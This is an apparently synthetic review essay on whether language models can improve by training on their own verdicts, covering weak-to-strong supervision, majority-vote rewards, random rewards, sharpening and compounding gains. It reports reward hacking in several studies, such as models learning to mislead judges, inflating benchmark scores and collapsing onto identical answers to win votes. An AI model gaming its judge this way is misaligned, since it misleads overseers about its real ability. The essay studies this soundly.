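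A student can exceed its supervisor if the correct pattern is easier to learn than the mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels ten similar film reviews that should all get the same label, and gets seven right, with no pattern to its three errors. A student that treats the reviews alike will learn the majority label and get all ten right. But if the supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review, the student can learn that mistake as a rule.

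The students did copy some errors. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term is a form of self-training, because the student learns partly from its own predictions.

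Results were weakest on the task most relevant here, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Weak labels may therefore bring out a strong model's knowledge of sentiment or common sense much more easily than its ability to judge answers.

Later work has improved the method without making it dependable. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses only some of the weak labels. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it achieved 65% recovery on a set of science questions, compared with 61% for the confidence method. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it achieved 15%, compared with −11% for the confidence method, whose student ended up worse than its supervisor.

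*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that weak-to-strong generalization only works if the student has knowledge from pretraining. The proof uses a simplified model of pretraining, and the experiments with language models mostly concern judging whether answers are helpful and harmless.

A weaker model can also supply verdicts instead of labels. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, GPT-4o scored 42% on the integration exam, and a version of Qwen trained on the output of a DeepSeek model scored 50%. Qwen's score rose to 67% when GPT-4o judged its answers during training. GPT-4o could evidently recognise good solutions well enough to improve a model that was already better at finding them.

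In these cases, the weaker model's feedback directs the stronger model towards the task, and the stronger model supplies knowledge that its supervisor lacks. When a model judges itself, the judge and the student have the same knowledge and are likely to make the same mistakes, so the student has no better understanding to help it correct a bad verdict.

Weak-to-strong training also reverses the roles in the argument for self-improvement. Here the stronger model improves, while the weaker one stays as it was.

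## Telling a capability gain from a higher judge score

When a model trains on its own verdicts, it usually comes to accept more of its own answers. The answers may have become more accurate, or just more convincing to the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured acceptance and accuracy separately. A small model, Qwen3 4B, answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation. After two rounds, it accepted 93.8% of its answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, but its accuracy on those problems went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

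### The hidden check

Zhou found this by comparing each final answer with GSM8K's answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward, and the test problems differed from the training problems, so the model could learn to pass this check only by getting better at solving problems.

How far the judge overstates accuracy depends on two kinds of mistake:

accepted − correct = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected).

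Before training, 79.1% of the answers were wrong and the judge accepted 65.1% of those, which added 51.5 points to the judge score. It rejected about 4% of the right answers, which subtracted 0.8 points. The judge therefore overstated accuracy by 50.7 points before training and by about 74 points after it.

The overstatement cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can reach 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length before it answered. When models could reason, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the overstatement was only 9 to 13 points. A model's verdicts can therefore be most misleading on problems near the limit of its ability.

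To find out whether the judge had become more lenient or the wrong answers more convincing, Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3 14B.

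Zhou then repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by three points and the overstatement hardly changed, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method. But three points is a small gain for perfect verdicts, and the training, with 128 questions per round, was too short to teach the model much under any reward. The experiment clearly shows that a judge's score can rise without a gain in accuracy, but it is weak evidence that self-judging cannot improve accuracy.

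When Zhou repeated the procedure five times with Gemma 3 12B, the inflation occurred in only three runs, where the judge's score rose without a gain in accuracy. The score did not rise in the other two.

### Using a stronger judge as the check

Without an answer key, researchers often check a trained model with a stronger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard and had it score about 164,000 examples. They used these examples to train smaller Qwen3 models to score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained three other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, for up to 1,200 updates, with the smaller judges' scores as the reward. Finally, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

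When the training judge gave a score immediately, most of the trained models eventually earned close to the maximum from it, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell. Using a larger training judge generally delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

When the judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring, both measures rose together, which met the researchers' standard for success. But when the researchers read over 100 of Llama's answers, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what users asked. The same deception also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Llama scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing requests, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind o3 at 92.4%.

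Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted these outcomes. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a reasoning judge with 4 billion (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet when gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models, those trained with the larger judge scored badly, while Llama trained with the smaller judge scored well.

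### Comparing six sources of reward

A gain on held-out ground truth would show that a model had improved, but not that its verdicts caused the improvement, because training can change how a model lays out its answers or how it reasons, whatever the reward. To isolate the effect of the verdicts, a researcher could train copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same amount of computation, and vary only the source of the reward. The computation used for judging has to count towards that amount, because writing a verdict on every answer takes far more computation than checking an answer key.

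| Source of the reward | What the result can rule out |
|---|---|
| The model itself | If accuracy rises, that the higher judge score is only reward hacking |
| A weaker judge | If it does as well as self-judging, that the gain depends on what only the model itself can recognise |
| A stronger judge | If it does much better, that the training method is what limits self-judging (the extra gain is distillation) |
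| Majority vote among the model's answers | If it does as well, that the gain requires the model to judge quality |
| Chance | If it does as well, that the gain depends on the verdicts at all |
| Ground truth | If accuracy rises, that the model has nothing to gain from this training |

Suppose the original model scores 40% on held-out problems, the copy trained on random rewards 43%, the self-judging copy 46% and the ground-truth copy 55%. Random rewards add 3 points without any information about quality, so the random-reward copy is the better baseline. Measured from it, self-judging recovers 3 of the 12 points that ground truth adds, or 25%. Measuring from the original model would make self-judging seem to recover 6 of 15 points, or 40%. If a copy trained on majority-vote rewards scored 45%, only one point of the self-judging copy's gain might require the model to judge quality.

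The 3-point lead over random rewards could be noise. With 500 test problems per copy, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 5,000 problems per copy. Testing every copy on the same problems also reduces the error, but training results vary by chance too, as Zhou's five Gemma runs show, so each source of reward needs several runs.

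### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards can add far more than three points. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Ground-truth rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, majority-vote rewards by 27.1, and random rewards by 21.4. Even rewarding incorrect answers added 24.1 points. Majority voting achieved 93% of the ground-truth gain over the original model, and 74% (5.7 of 7.7 points) of the ground-truth gain over the model trained with random rewards.

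*Spurious Rewards* also reports that such rewards often fail to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and concludes that the gains on Qwen do not necessarily reflect a real improvement in capability. A researcher who tested self-judging only on Qwen could therefore attribute a gain to the model's verdicts when random rewards would also have produced it.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards can help. One explanation involves clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. According to *Spurious Rewards*, clipping can make tokens that were already likely even more likely, even when the rewards carry no information. With a 20% limit, for example, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% in one update, but the limit never restrains a token at 90%, because a 20% rise would take it above 100%.

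One such habit in these Qwen models is reasoning in code, which correlates with higher accuracy in mathematics. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers that reason in code from about 65% to over 90%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is, and does not extract useful information from the reward.

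The model may also have seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only training with correct rewards gave stable gains.

Other researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, because they find the effect of clipping too small to explain them and see gains in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the prompt also matters. When OLMo 2 was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The same happened with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1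 8B. A prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It notes that the random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems newer than the model. A convincing test of self-judging therefore needs problems the model could not have seen and more than one family of models.

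A fair comparison also needs a good prompt for the untrained model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what the original model achieves when its prompt includes worked examples or asks it to reason step by step. If a better prompt produces the same gain, training may only have changed how the model presents or approaches its answers.

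### Rewards from majority votes

Majority voting provides a reward without the model judging any answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples many answers to each question from a model, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. It trains directly on benchmark questions without using their known answers.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives a model towards always giving its most probable answer, whether right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions. On each of another 30, it is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. Its accuracy is 54%. After complete training on its votes, it would always be right on the 70 and always wrong on the 30, so its accuracy would rise to 70%. The gain is real, but the model could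 no longer solve 30 questions that it sometimes got right before.

Training on one question can also affect the answers to others. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a small Qwen model on competition problems. On some, the model learned from correct majority answers, and it also solved problems that the majority had missed. On others, it lost solutions it had at the start, which the paper attributes to repeatedly rewarding the wrong majority answer.

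In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains last. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, taking new votes throughout training, and measured its accuracy on separate competition problems. With two of the training sets, the vote-trained model roughly matched the best accuracy of a model trained on ground truth. With the third and harder set, DAPO, its accuracy at first rose about as fast as the ground-truth model's. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the ground-truth model's final performance, and then collapsed.

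The model's reward rose suddenly as its accuracy fell, because it had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, and identical answers always win the vote. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) found a similar sharp decline in three other Qwen models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained on science problems earned full rewards for wrong answers late in training because all its samples agreed.

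Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set; 174 problems, about 1% of DAPO, were enough. Another was to take all the votes from the original model before training began, so that the model being trained could not change the labels by becoming more uniform. This produced about the same accuracy and much steadier training. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they identified without an answer key by choosing those with the largest majorities. The model still reached accuracy comparable to ground-truth training on all of DAPO.

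Unlike stopping at the right moment, the other two remedies don't require any ground truth, so they are compatible with narrow self-improvement. The gains on held-out problems are evidence for it, but the evidence would be stronger if it came from another model, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved a lot with random rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies why majority-vote rewards often work about as well as ground truth, still describes the conditions for success as unsettled.

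Voting by exact match doesn't work for translations or summaries, which rarely match word for word. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead favoured the answer closest in meaning to the model's other answers, and compared this with having the model judge its own answers. The study trained six small Llama and Qwen models and scored their translations from four languages by overlap with reference translations. Self-judging lowered the score in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and language, while voting by similarity raised it in all 24. Overlap with a reference is an imperfect measure of translation quality, but in this experiment similarity among a model's answers was clearly more useful than the model's own judgements of them.

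### Self-judging compared with ground truth

A June 2026 study, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-judging with ground truth. Its main tasks were knights-and-knaves puzzles. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train Gemma 3 models of three sizes and Qwen2.5 7B. In the main comparison, they trained the Gemma models on puzzles with two or three characters and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

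In the simplest method, the model judged each of its answers several times and kept only those on which its verdicts were consistent enough. In the second, it also gave itself feedback on a rejected answer and tried again. If it accepted the new version, the two became a training pair. For comparison, a script with the answer key judged the answers in place of the model. The table shows accuracy on all the test puzzles.

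| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The simplest method recovered about 60% of the gain from ground truth for the two larger Gemma models, but only 13% for the smallest and 16% for Qwen. With revision, Gemma 3 12B recovered 87%. That figure somewhat overstates how well self-judging works, because the ground-truth version seems to have had no revision step. Revision also required much more computation.

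The results for Gemma's own verdicts come from the best of four settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. With the other three settings, the smallest model ended up worse than it started, at 5.6% to 6.5%. As with the judging prompts in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, a developer without ground truth would not have known which setting to choose.

Gemma 3 4B improved although it was a poor judge. It accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones. Even a small difference between the two acceptance rates can apparently be useful over many training pairs.

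Gemma 3 4B's own verdicts could replace ground truth in the first stage of training, on easier puzzles, but not in the second, on puzzles with four or five characters. The model reached 53.3% with ground truth in both stages, and the same score with its own verdicts in the first stage and ground truth in the second. With its own verdicts in both stages, it reached 44.8%. When the first stage used ground truth, a second stage of self-judging added at most 1.4 points.

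The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 more varied problems, Gemma 3 4B rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems involving tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Many of the training problems had no answer that a script could check, so there was no model trained on ground-truth rewards to compare it with. The researchers suspect that the model could not reliably tell a plausible but faulty solution from a correct one. With gains this small, a comparison with a model trained on random rewards would be especially useful.

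### Safeguards

Some safeguards proposed in 2026 change how the judge reaches a verdict. Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. On the 128 sample problems, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the result. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer, which it accepted only if the two matched exactly. When Zhou used these verdicts as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, even after training.

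The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, which Qwen3 4B did 93% of the time when allowed to reason. It worsened results for a small model judging computer programs, because most of the programs that model wrote were wrong. The judge also loses the ability that premise 3 describes, because it can reward only answers that match its own. The method does not yet work for essays or other answers that cannot match exactly.

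*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes treating a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong. Its method also marks some answers as wrong, so the model can learn which answers to avoid even when there is no trustworthy majority.

Another approach is to take the final decision away from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the prompts of AI agents, mostly ones that review contracts. One model proposes a change and another judges it, but neither can apply it. Fixed rules limit the size of each change and check that the output still has the required format. The system rejects any change that breaks a rule, even if the judge approves it. It also reverses any change that lowers the measured success rate.

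In about 50 rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had lowered the success rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is one engineer's account of his own system, and it includes no comparison without the checks, so it is unclear how much they improved the final result.

Wahi also sets aside test cases at the start. The models that propose and judge changes never see them, and the system reports only the overall score on them. In the largest set, the success rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The similarity is encouraging, but the hidden gain comes from only two cases, and most of the other hidden sets had four to eight cases in total.

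Hidden data also becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a model would each answer half of all questions correctly, and a developer tests each version on 100 hidden questions. The best score will be about 59% on average, by chance. The developer would need new questions to find out that the winning version is no better than the others.

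Another safeguard is to include a test case that no honest attempt could pass. Wahi had one by accident in a set of 47 contract cases, because the set's author had written an impossible answer into the key. Agents that could read the stored answers scored 100%, which was suspicious because it meant they had passed the impossible case. Without that access, they scored 68.1%.

Answer keys also contain more ordinary mistakes. In another of Wahi's test sets, a software error had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, so contracts that lacked required tax clauses counted as acceptable. The system then removed correct tax rules from the agent's prompt because following them lowered the score. A better judge would not have helped, because the judge had applied the faulty labels exactly as given and somebody had to check the labels themselves.

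## Whether the gains add new ability and whether they compound

When training on its own verdicts really does improve a model, the model may be giving good answers that it already gave sometimes more reliably, or it may be solving problems it could never solve before. If it is only becoming more consistent, repeated training will eventually stop helping, because there will be no inconsistency left to remove.

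### Sharpening

Processing data cannot add information to it, a result in information theory known as the data-processing inequality. A model that trains only on its own output therefore can't gain information it lacked at the start, so it isn't obvious why such training should help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) answer in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model may hold useful information that rarely appears in its ordinary output. Training can make that information easier to reach, which they call sharpening.

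In their formal setting, a base model gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability π₀(*y* | *x*). A self-reward *r*(*x*, *y*), calculated from the base model alone, scores each answer. It could be the model's verdict as a judge or a measure of its confidence. A sharpened model is one that approximately satisfies

answer to *x* = the *y* with the highest *r*(*x*, *y*).

This definition does not include correctness, so sharpening raises accuracy only if answers with high self-reward also tend to be right. Whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

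Huang and colleagues use the simplest self-reward in their proofs, the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. Training can help a model find its own most probable answer, because the model writes one token at a time and can easily miss it. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, it has three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Software that always takes the most likely token starts with A and misses the most probable answer.

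Sharpening would make the model give the 36% answer nearly every time, whether it is right or wrong, much as training on majority votes does. A model's own verdicts can shift probability between answers, but they can't add a fact the model never learned.

Huang and colleagues tested this self-reward on seven models and six sets of questions. Each model wrote 50 answers to a question and kept the most probable one. Compared with always taking the most likely token, this raised accuracy in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and question set and lowered it in 18. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose by 26% relative to its starting level for Mistral 7B and fell by 7% for Llama 3.2 3B. They conclude that sharpening can often help, and training on the selected answers also helped in the cases they tried. But given the 18 drops in accuracy, probability alone looks like an unreliable guide to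 quality, at least for these small, older models.

Sharpening also needs the good answers to have some probability in the first place. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

*C* = the average over questions of 1 / π₀(best answer | *x*),

where the best answer is the one with the highest self-reward. If the model gives the best answer 1% of the time, that question contributes 100, which is the average number of samples needed to see the answer once. A few difficult questions can dominate the average. Suppose a model gives the best answer half the time on 90 questions and once in 10,000 attempts on another 10. *C* is then about 1,002, and the 10 difficult questions account for nearly all of it.

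Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and scores them needs a number of samples at least proportional to *C*. Training on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum. A method that keeps updating the model while it samples, with a bonus for trying unusual answers, can sometimes avoid the dependence on *C* because it uses some answers to guide its search for others. It can then find rare answers with fewer samples. However, the self-reward still comes from the base model, so the search cannot correct the base model's scoring errors.

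### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Researchers use pass@k to tell sharpening from new ability. It is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 10%, this is 10% for one attempt and over 99.99% for a hundred.

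Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, of which 60 are easy for a model, 20 are hard and 20 are beyond it. The table shows the model's success rate per attempt before training and after three imagined kinds of training.

| | 60 easy problems | 20 hard problems | 20 unsolved problems | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 0% | 32% | 80% |
| More consistent | 80% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
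| More consistent but less varied | 80% | 0% | 0% | 48% | 60% |
| New ability | 50% | 10% | 5% | 33% | 99.9% |

The more consistent model gains 18 points on pass@1 and nothing on pass@100. The model with new ability gains only one point on pass@1, so a developer who measured only pass@1 would hardly notice that it can now solve 20 more problems.

A model that never solves a problem in 100 attempts may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 0.1%, it has a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on the number of attempts. Lucky guesses are another difficulty, since random guessing on a four-option question will almost certainly produce at least one right answer in 100 tries. Pass@k is more informative for programs that have to pass a test suite, because lucky guesses are much less likely to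 succeed there.

### The dispute over new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The rewards came from answer keys and test suites, so this was not narrow self-improvement. The comparison is still relevant because, if training on correct verdicts only sharpens a model, training on its own, less accurate verdicts is unlikely to do more.

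The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. In one comparison, the original model could solve almost all the competition problems that its trained version could.

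To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning. They also found that a model trained on the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 still solved considerably more problems than its original version as the number of attempts grew. Distillation can therefore extend what a model can do, which fits the information argument, because the teacher supplies information from outside the model.

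Other researchers have since reported exceptions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) credits a curriculum, a planned progression of training tasks, with taking models beyond what the original models could do. A curriculum can also bring in outside information if a person or a stronger model designs it.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not extend the reach of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but did on questions where the model had to look up one fact before it could know what to search for next. Training on expert examples of the same tasks reduced the model's reach on those questions. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning shifts probability between strategies, which can extend a model's reach if the model already uses the right strategy occasionally.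 The experiment covered only one model and 200 training problems.

For example, suppose a task needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 100,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.3%. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success on each step to 60%, it completes the task 7.8% of the time and its pass@256 is almost 100%. The model has learned no new step, but it can now do something it almost never did before. For tasks with many steps, the difference between sharpening and new ability is therefore a matter of degree.

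The broadest of these comparisons is Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which covers 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning. All of them started from models that already reasoned at length. Yang gave each pair of models eight attempts per problem and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, which is answering before the limit on tokens runs out
- reliability, which is being right more often once finished
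- reach, which is solving problems that the original got wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus the reverse

Subtracting the reverse matters because either model can miss a problem eight times by chance. On the main set of physics problems, with each model given the token limit used in its training, reliability added 2.6 points on average, finishing added 1.7 and reach added 0.3. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

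Yang also checked 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the original model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, and in 9 it was due to the form of the answer. Only 3 seemed to involve physics that the original model had not managed.

The strict definition of reach leaves out problems on which the original model never succeeded but sometimes ran out of tokens. If Yang had counted those as unsolved, the reach of ProRL v2, which was trained for unusually long, would have been 6.7 points. Yang also cites a 2025 study reporting that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Because most of the starting models had learned from stronger teachers, they may have had less left to discover than a model that had only been pretrained.

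So reinforcement learning with ground truth seems mostly to make models more reliable, but also to add some new ability on tasks that combine several steps. None of these studies used a model's own verdicts as its reward.

### Adding up repeated gains

Sharpening can still be worth a great deal if it can go on for many rounds, but shrinking gains can limit the total. If the first round of training adds 6 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on. Their total never exceeds 12 points, and the first four rounds provide 11.25 of them.

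In general, if the first gain is *g* and each round keeps a share *s* of the previous gain, the total is

*g* / (1 − *s*).

With *g* at 6, the limit is 12 points when *s* is 0.5 and 30 points when *s* is 0.8. If *s* is 1, the model gains 6 points every round until it gets everything right.

The limit is hard to predict from early results. Suppose a researcher measures a second gain of 3 points, give or take one point. The share *s* could then be anywhere from one third to two thirds, and the total from 9 to 18 points.

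The judge largely determines *s*. In the earlier example of a model that starts at 30% accuracy, the gains did not fade over three rounds because the judge stayed 80% accurate. Suppose instead that the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% and then to 57.5%, halving its lead over guessing each time. The gains then fall from 12.6 points to 7.3 and then to less than 4. To keep the gains from fading, the judge has to improve at least as fast as the answers become harder to judge.

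*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a direct test of whether improvement compounds. A model must help produce a successor, which must then make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. For example, if a model needed 1,000 hours of computing to produce a successor that is 6 points better, the successor would pass by adding about 6 more points in fewer than 1,000 hours. The paper reserves the term "recursive improvement" for a process that passes this test over several generations. Successive gains of 6, 3 and 1.5 points fail the test at the first step, although the model improves every round.

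### How the gap changes during training

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes fading gains with equations borrowed from physics. It compares a model's ordinary answers (the "solver") with the answers the model selects from several samples (the "verifier"). It measures both by uncertainty, which is low when the model gives an answer a high probability. The difference between the two uncertainties is a version of the generation-verification gap, and in the paper's theory it drives all the improvement.

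Let *G* be the gap. In a simplified form of their equations, each round lowers the solver's uncertainty by α*G* and the verifier's by β*G*. The gap therefore changes at the rate

−(α − β) × *G*.

If α is larger than β, the solver catches up with the verifier, the gap shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time, and progress slows just as in the series 6, 3, 1.5. Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the solver's total improvement is

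*G*₀ × α / (α − β).

If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver's total gain equals the initial gap. The total is twice the initial gap if the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, and ten times the initial gap if it improves 90% as fast. If the two improve equally fast, the gap never closes and the gains don't shrink.

The dispute about compounding is therefore about whether β can match α. Sun and colleagues assume that it cannot and work out what follows, so their theory gives no independent reason to believe the assumption.

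Their experiments are at least consistent with it. Over ten passes of training on its own selected answers, Phi-4-mini improved from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% on school mathematics. Its selected answers stayed better than its ordinary ones, but the gap narrowed, and an exponential curve fitted the uncertainty figures closely. A close fit to ten points is weak support for a particular law, since many processes that level off look similar. The training also lowers uncertainty directly, so we would expect it to fall even if the answers were no better.

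The rise in accuracy is more convincing because the training did not use the known answers. However, Sun and colleagues measured it on the problems the model had practised on, and gains from repeated practice on a fixed set may level off sooner than gains from practice on new problems.

A further experiment compared three versions of a small model at different stages of development. The version that had been through reinforcement learning changed most slowly, and the version with the least specialised training changed fastest, apparently because earlier training had already closed much of the gap. Results from base models may therefore not carry over to finished products, which have usually had far more of this kind of training.

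### A judge that trains on its own checks

If the judge is the limit, a developer could also try to improve the judge with its own verdicts. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three recent models with up to 27 billion parameters. The judge read an answer and a list of criteria, explained its reasoning and marked each criterion YES or NO. A copy of the judge then checked that reasoning, and the score it gave was the judge's only reward. After every update, the copy received the judge's new parameters.

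Whether this worked depended on the form of the score. When the copy also replied with YES or NO, training made YES more likely in both roles. On a validation set, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while the judge's accuracy stayed at about 73%. When the copy instead gave a single score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%.

Liu and colleagues explain this by dividing the score *S* into parts,

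*S* = *aU* + *bB* + noise,

where *U* is the quality of the reasoning and *B* is the tendency to say YES. Training can raise *S* through either. The separate scale made *b* much smaller, though the researchers don't claim that it removed every shortcut.

The gains also depended on stopping at the right time. The table shows the main run with Qwen3.5 9B. The last row gives the correlation between the judge's scores for summaries and human ratings.

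| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria similar to the training data | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

At step 200, the judge was still improving on the familiar kind of criteria, but it had lost some or all of its gains on the other tests. The copy's scores became less faithful after about step 130. It gave high marks to mediocre reasoning and sometimes invented quotations to justify those marks. The other two models lost less by the end of training.

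To choose when to stop, Liu and colleagues combined the judge's accuracy, *A*, with the copy's average error, *e*, as a fraction of the 0-to-4 scale:

*V* = [*A* + 2(1 − *e*)] / 3.

The error counts double because training compares two scores at a time, and both can be wrong. Step 130 had the best score on this index. Choosing by accuracy on the hard criteria alone would have led to step 180, by which point the judge had improved on only two of the four outside tests.

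Calculating *V* requires 100 prompts that people have checked. The labels on these prompts were never used in the reward, but they were essential for choosing which version of the judge to keep. The result is close to narrow self-improvement but doesn't quite meet the definition.

*RecurSE* also bears on whether the checker has to improve. An improving checker clearly helped on the hard criteria, where the judge reached 73.7%, compared with 62.7% when the checker was a frozen copy. On the outside tests it helped modestly or not at all, with 85.9% against 85.0% for medical answers and almost no difference for summaries. A separate checker three times the size did worse on medical answers but slightly better on paired answers and summaries.

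The researchers also used the trained judge to label pairs of answers for the larger Qwen3.6 27B. Training on those labels raised the larger model's score on graduate-level science questions from 80.9% to 81.5%, whereas training on the untrained judge's labels lowered it to 79.0%. Better judging led to slightly better answers, but the researchers tested only one step from one model to another. They did not repeat the cycle to see whether the next gain would be larger or smaller.

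### Forces for and against compounding

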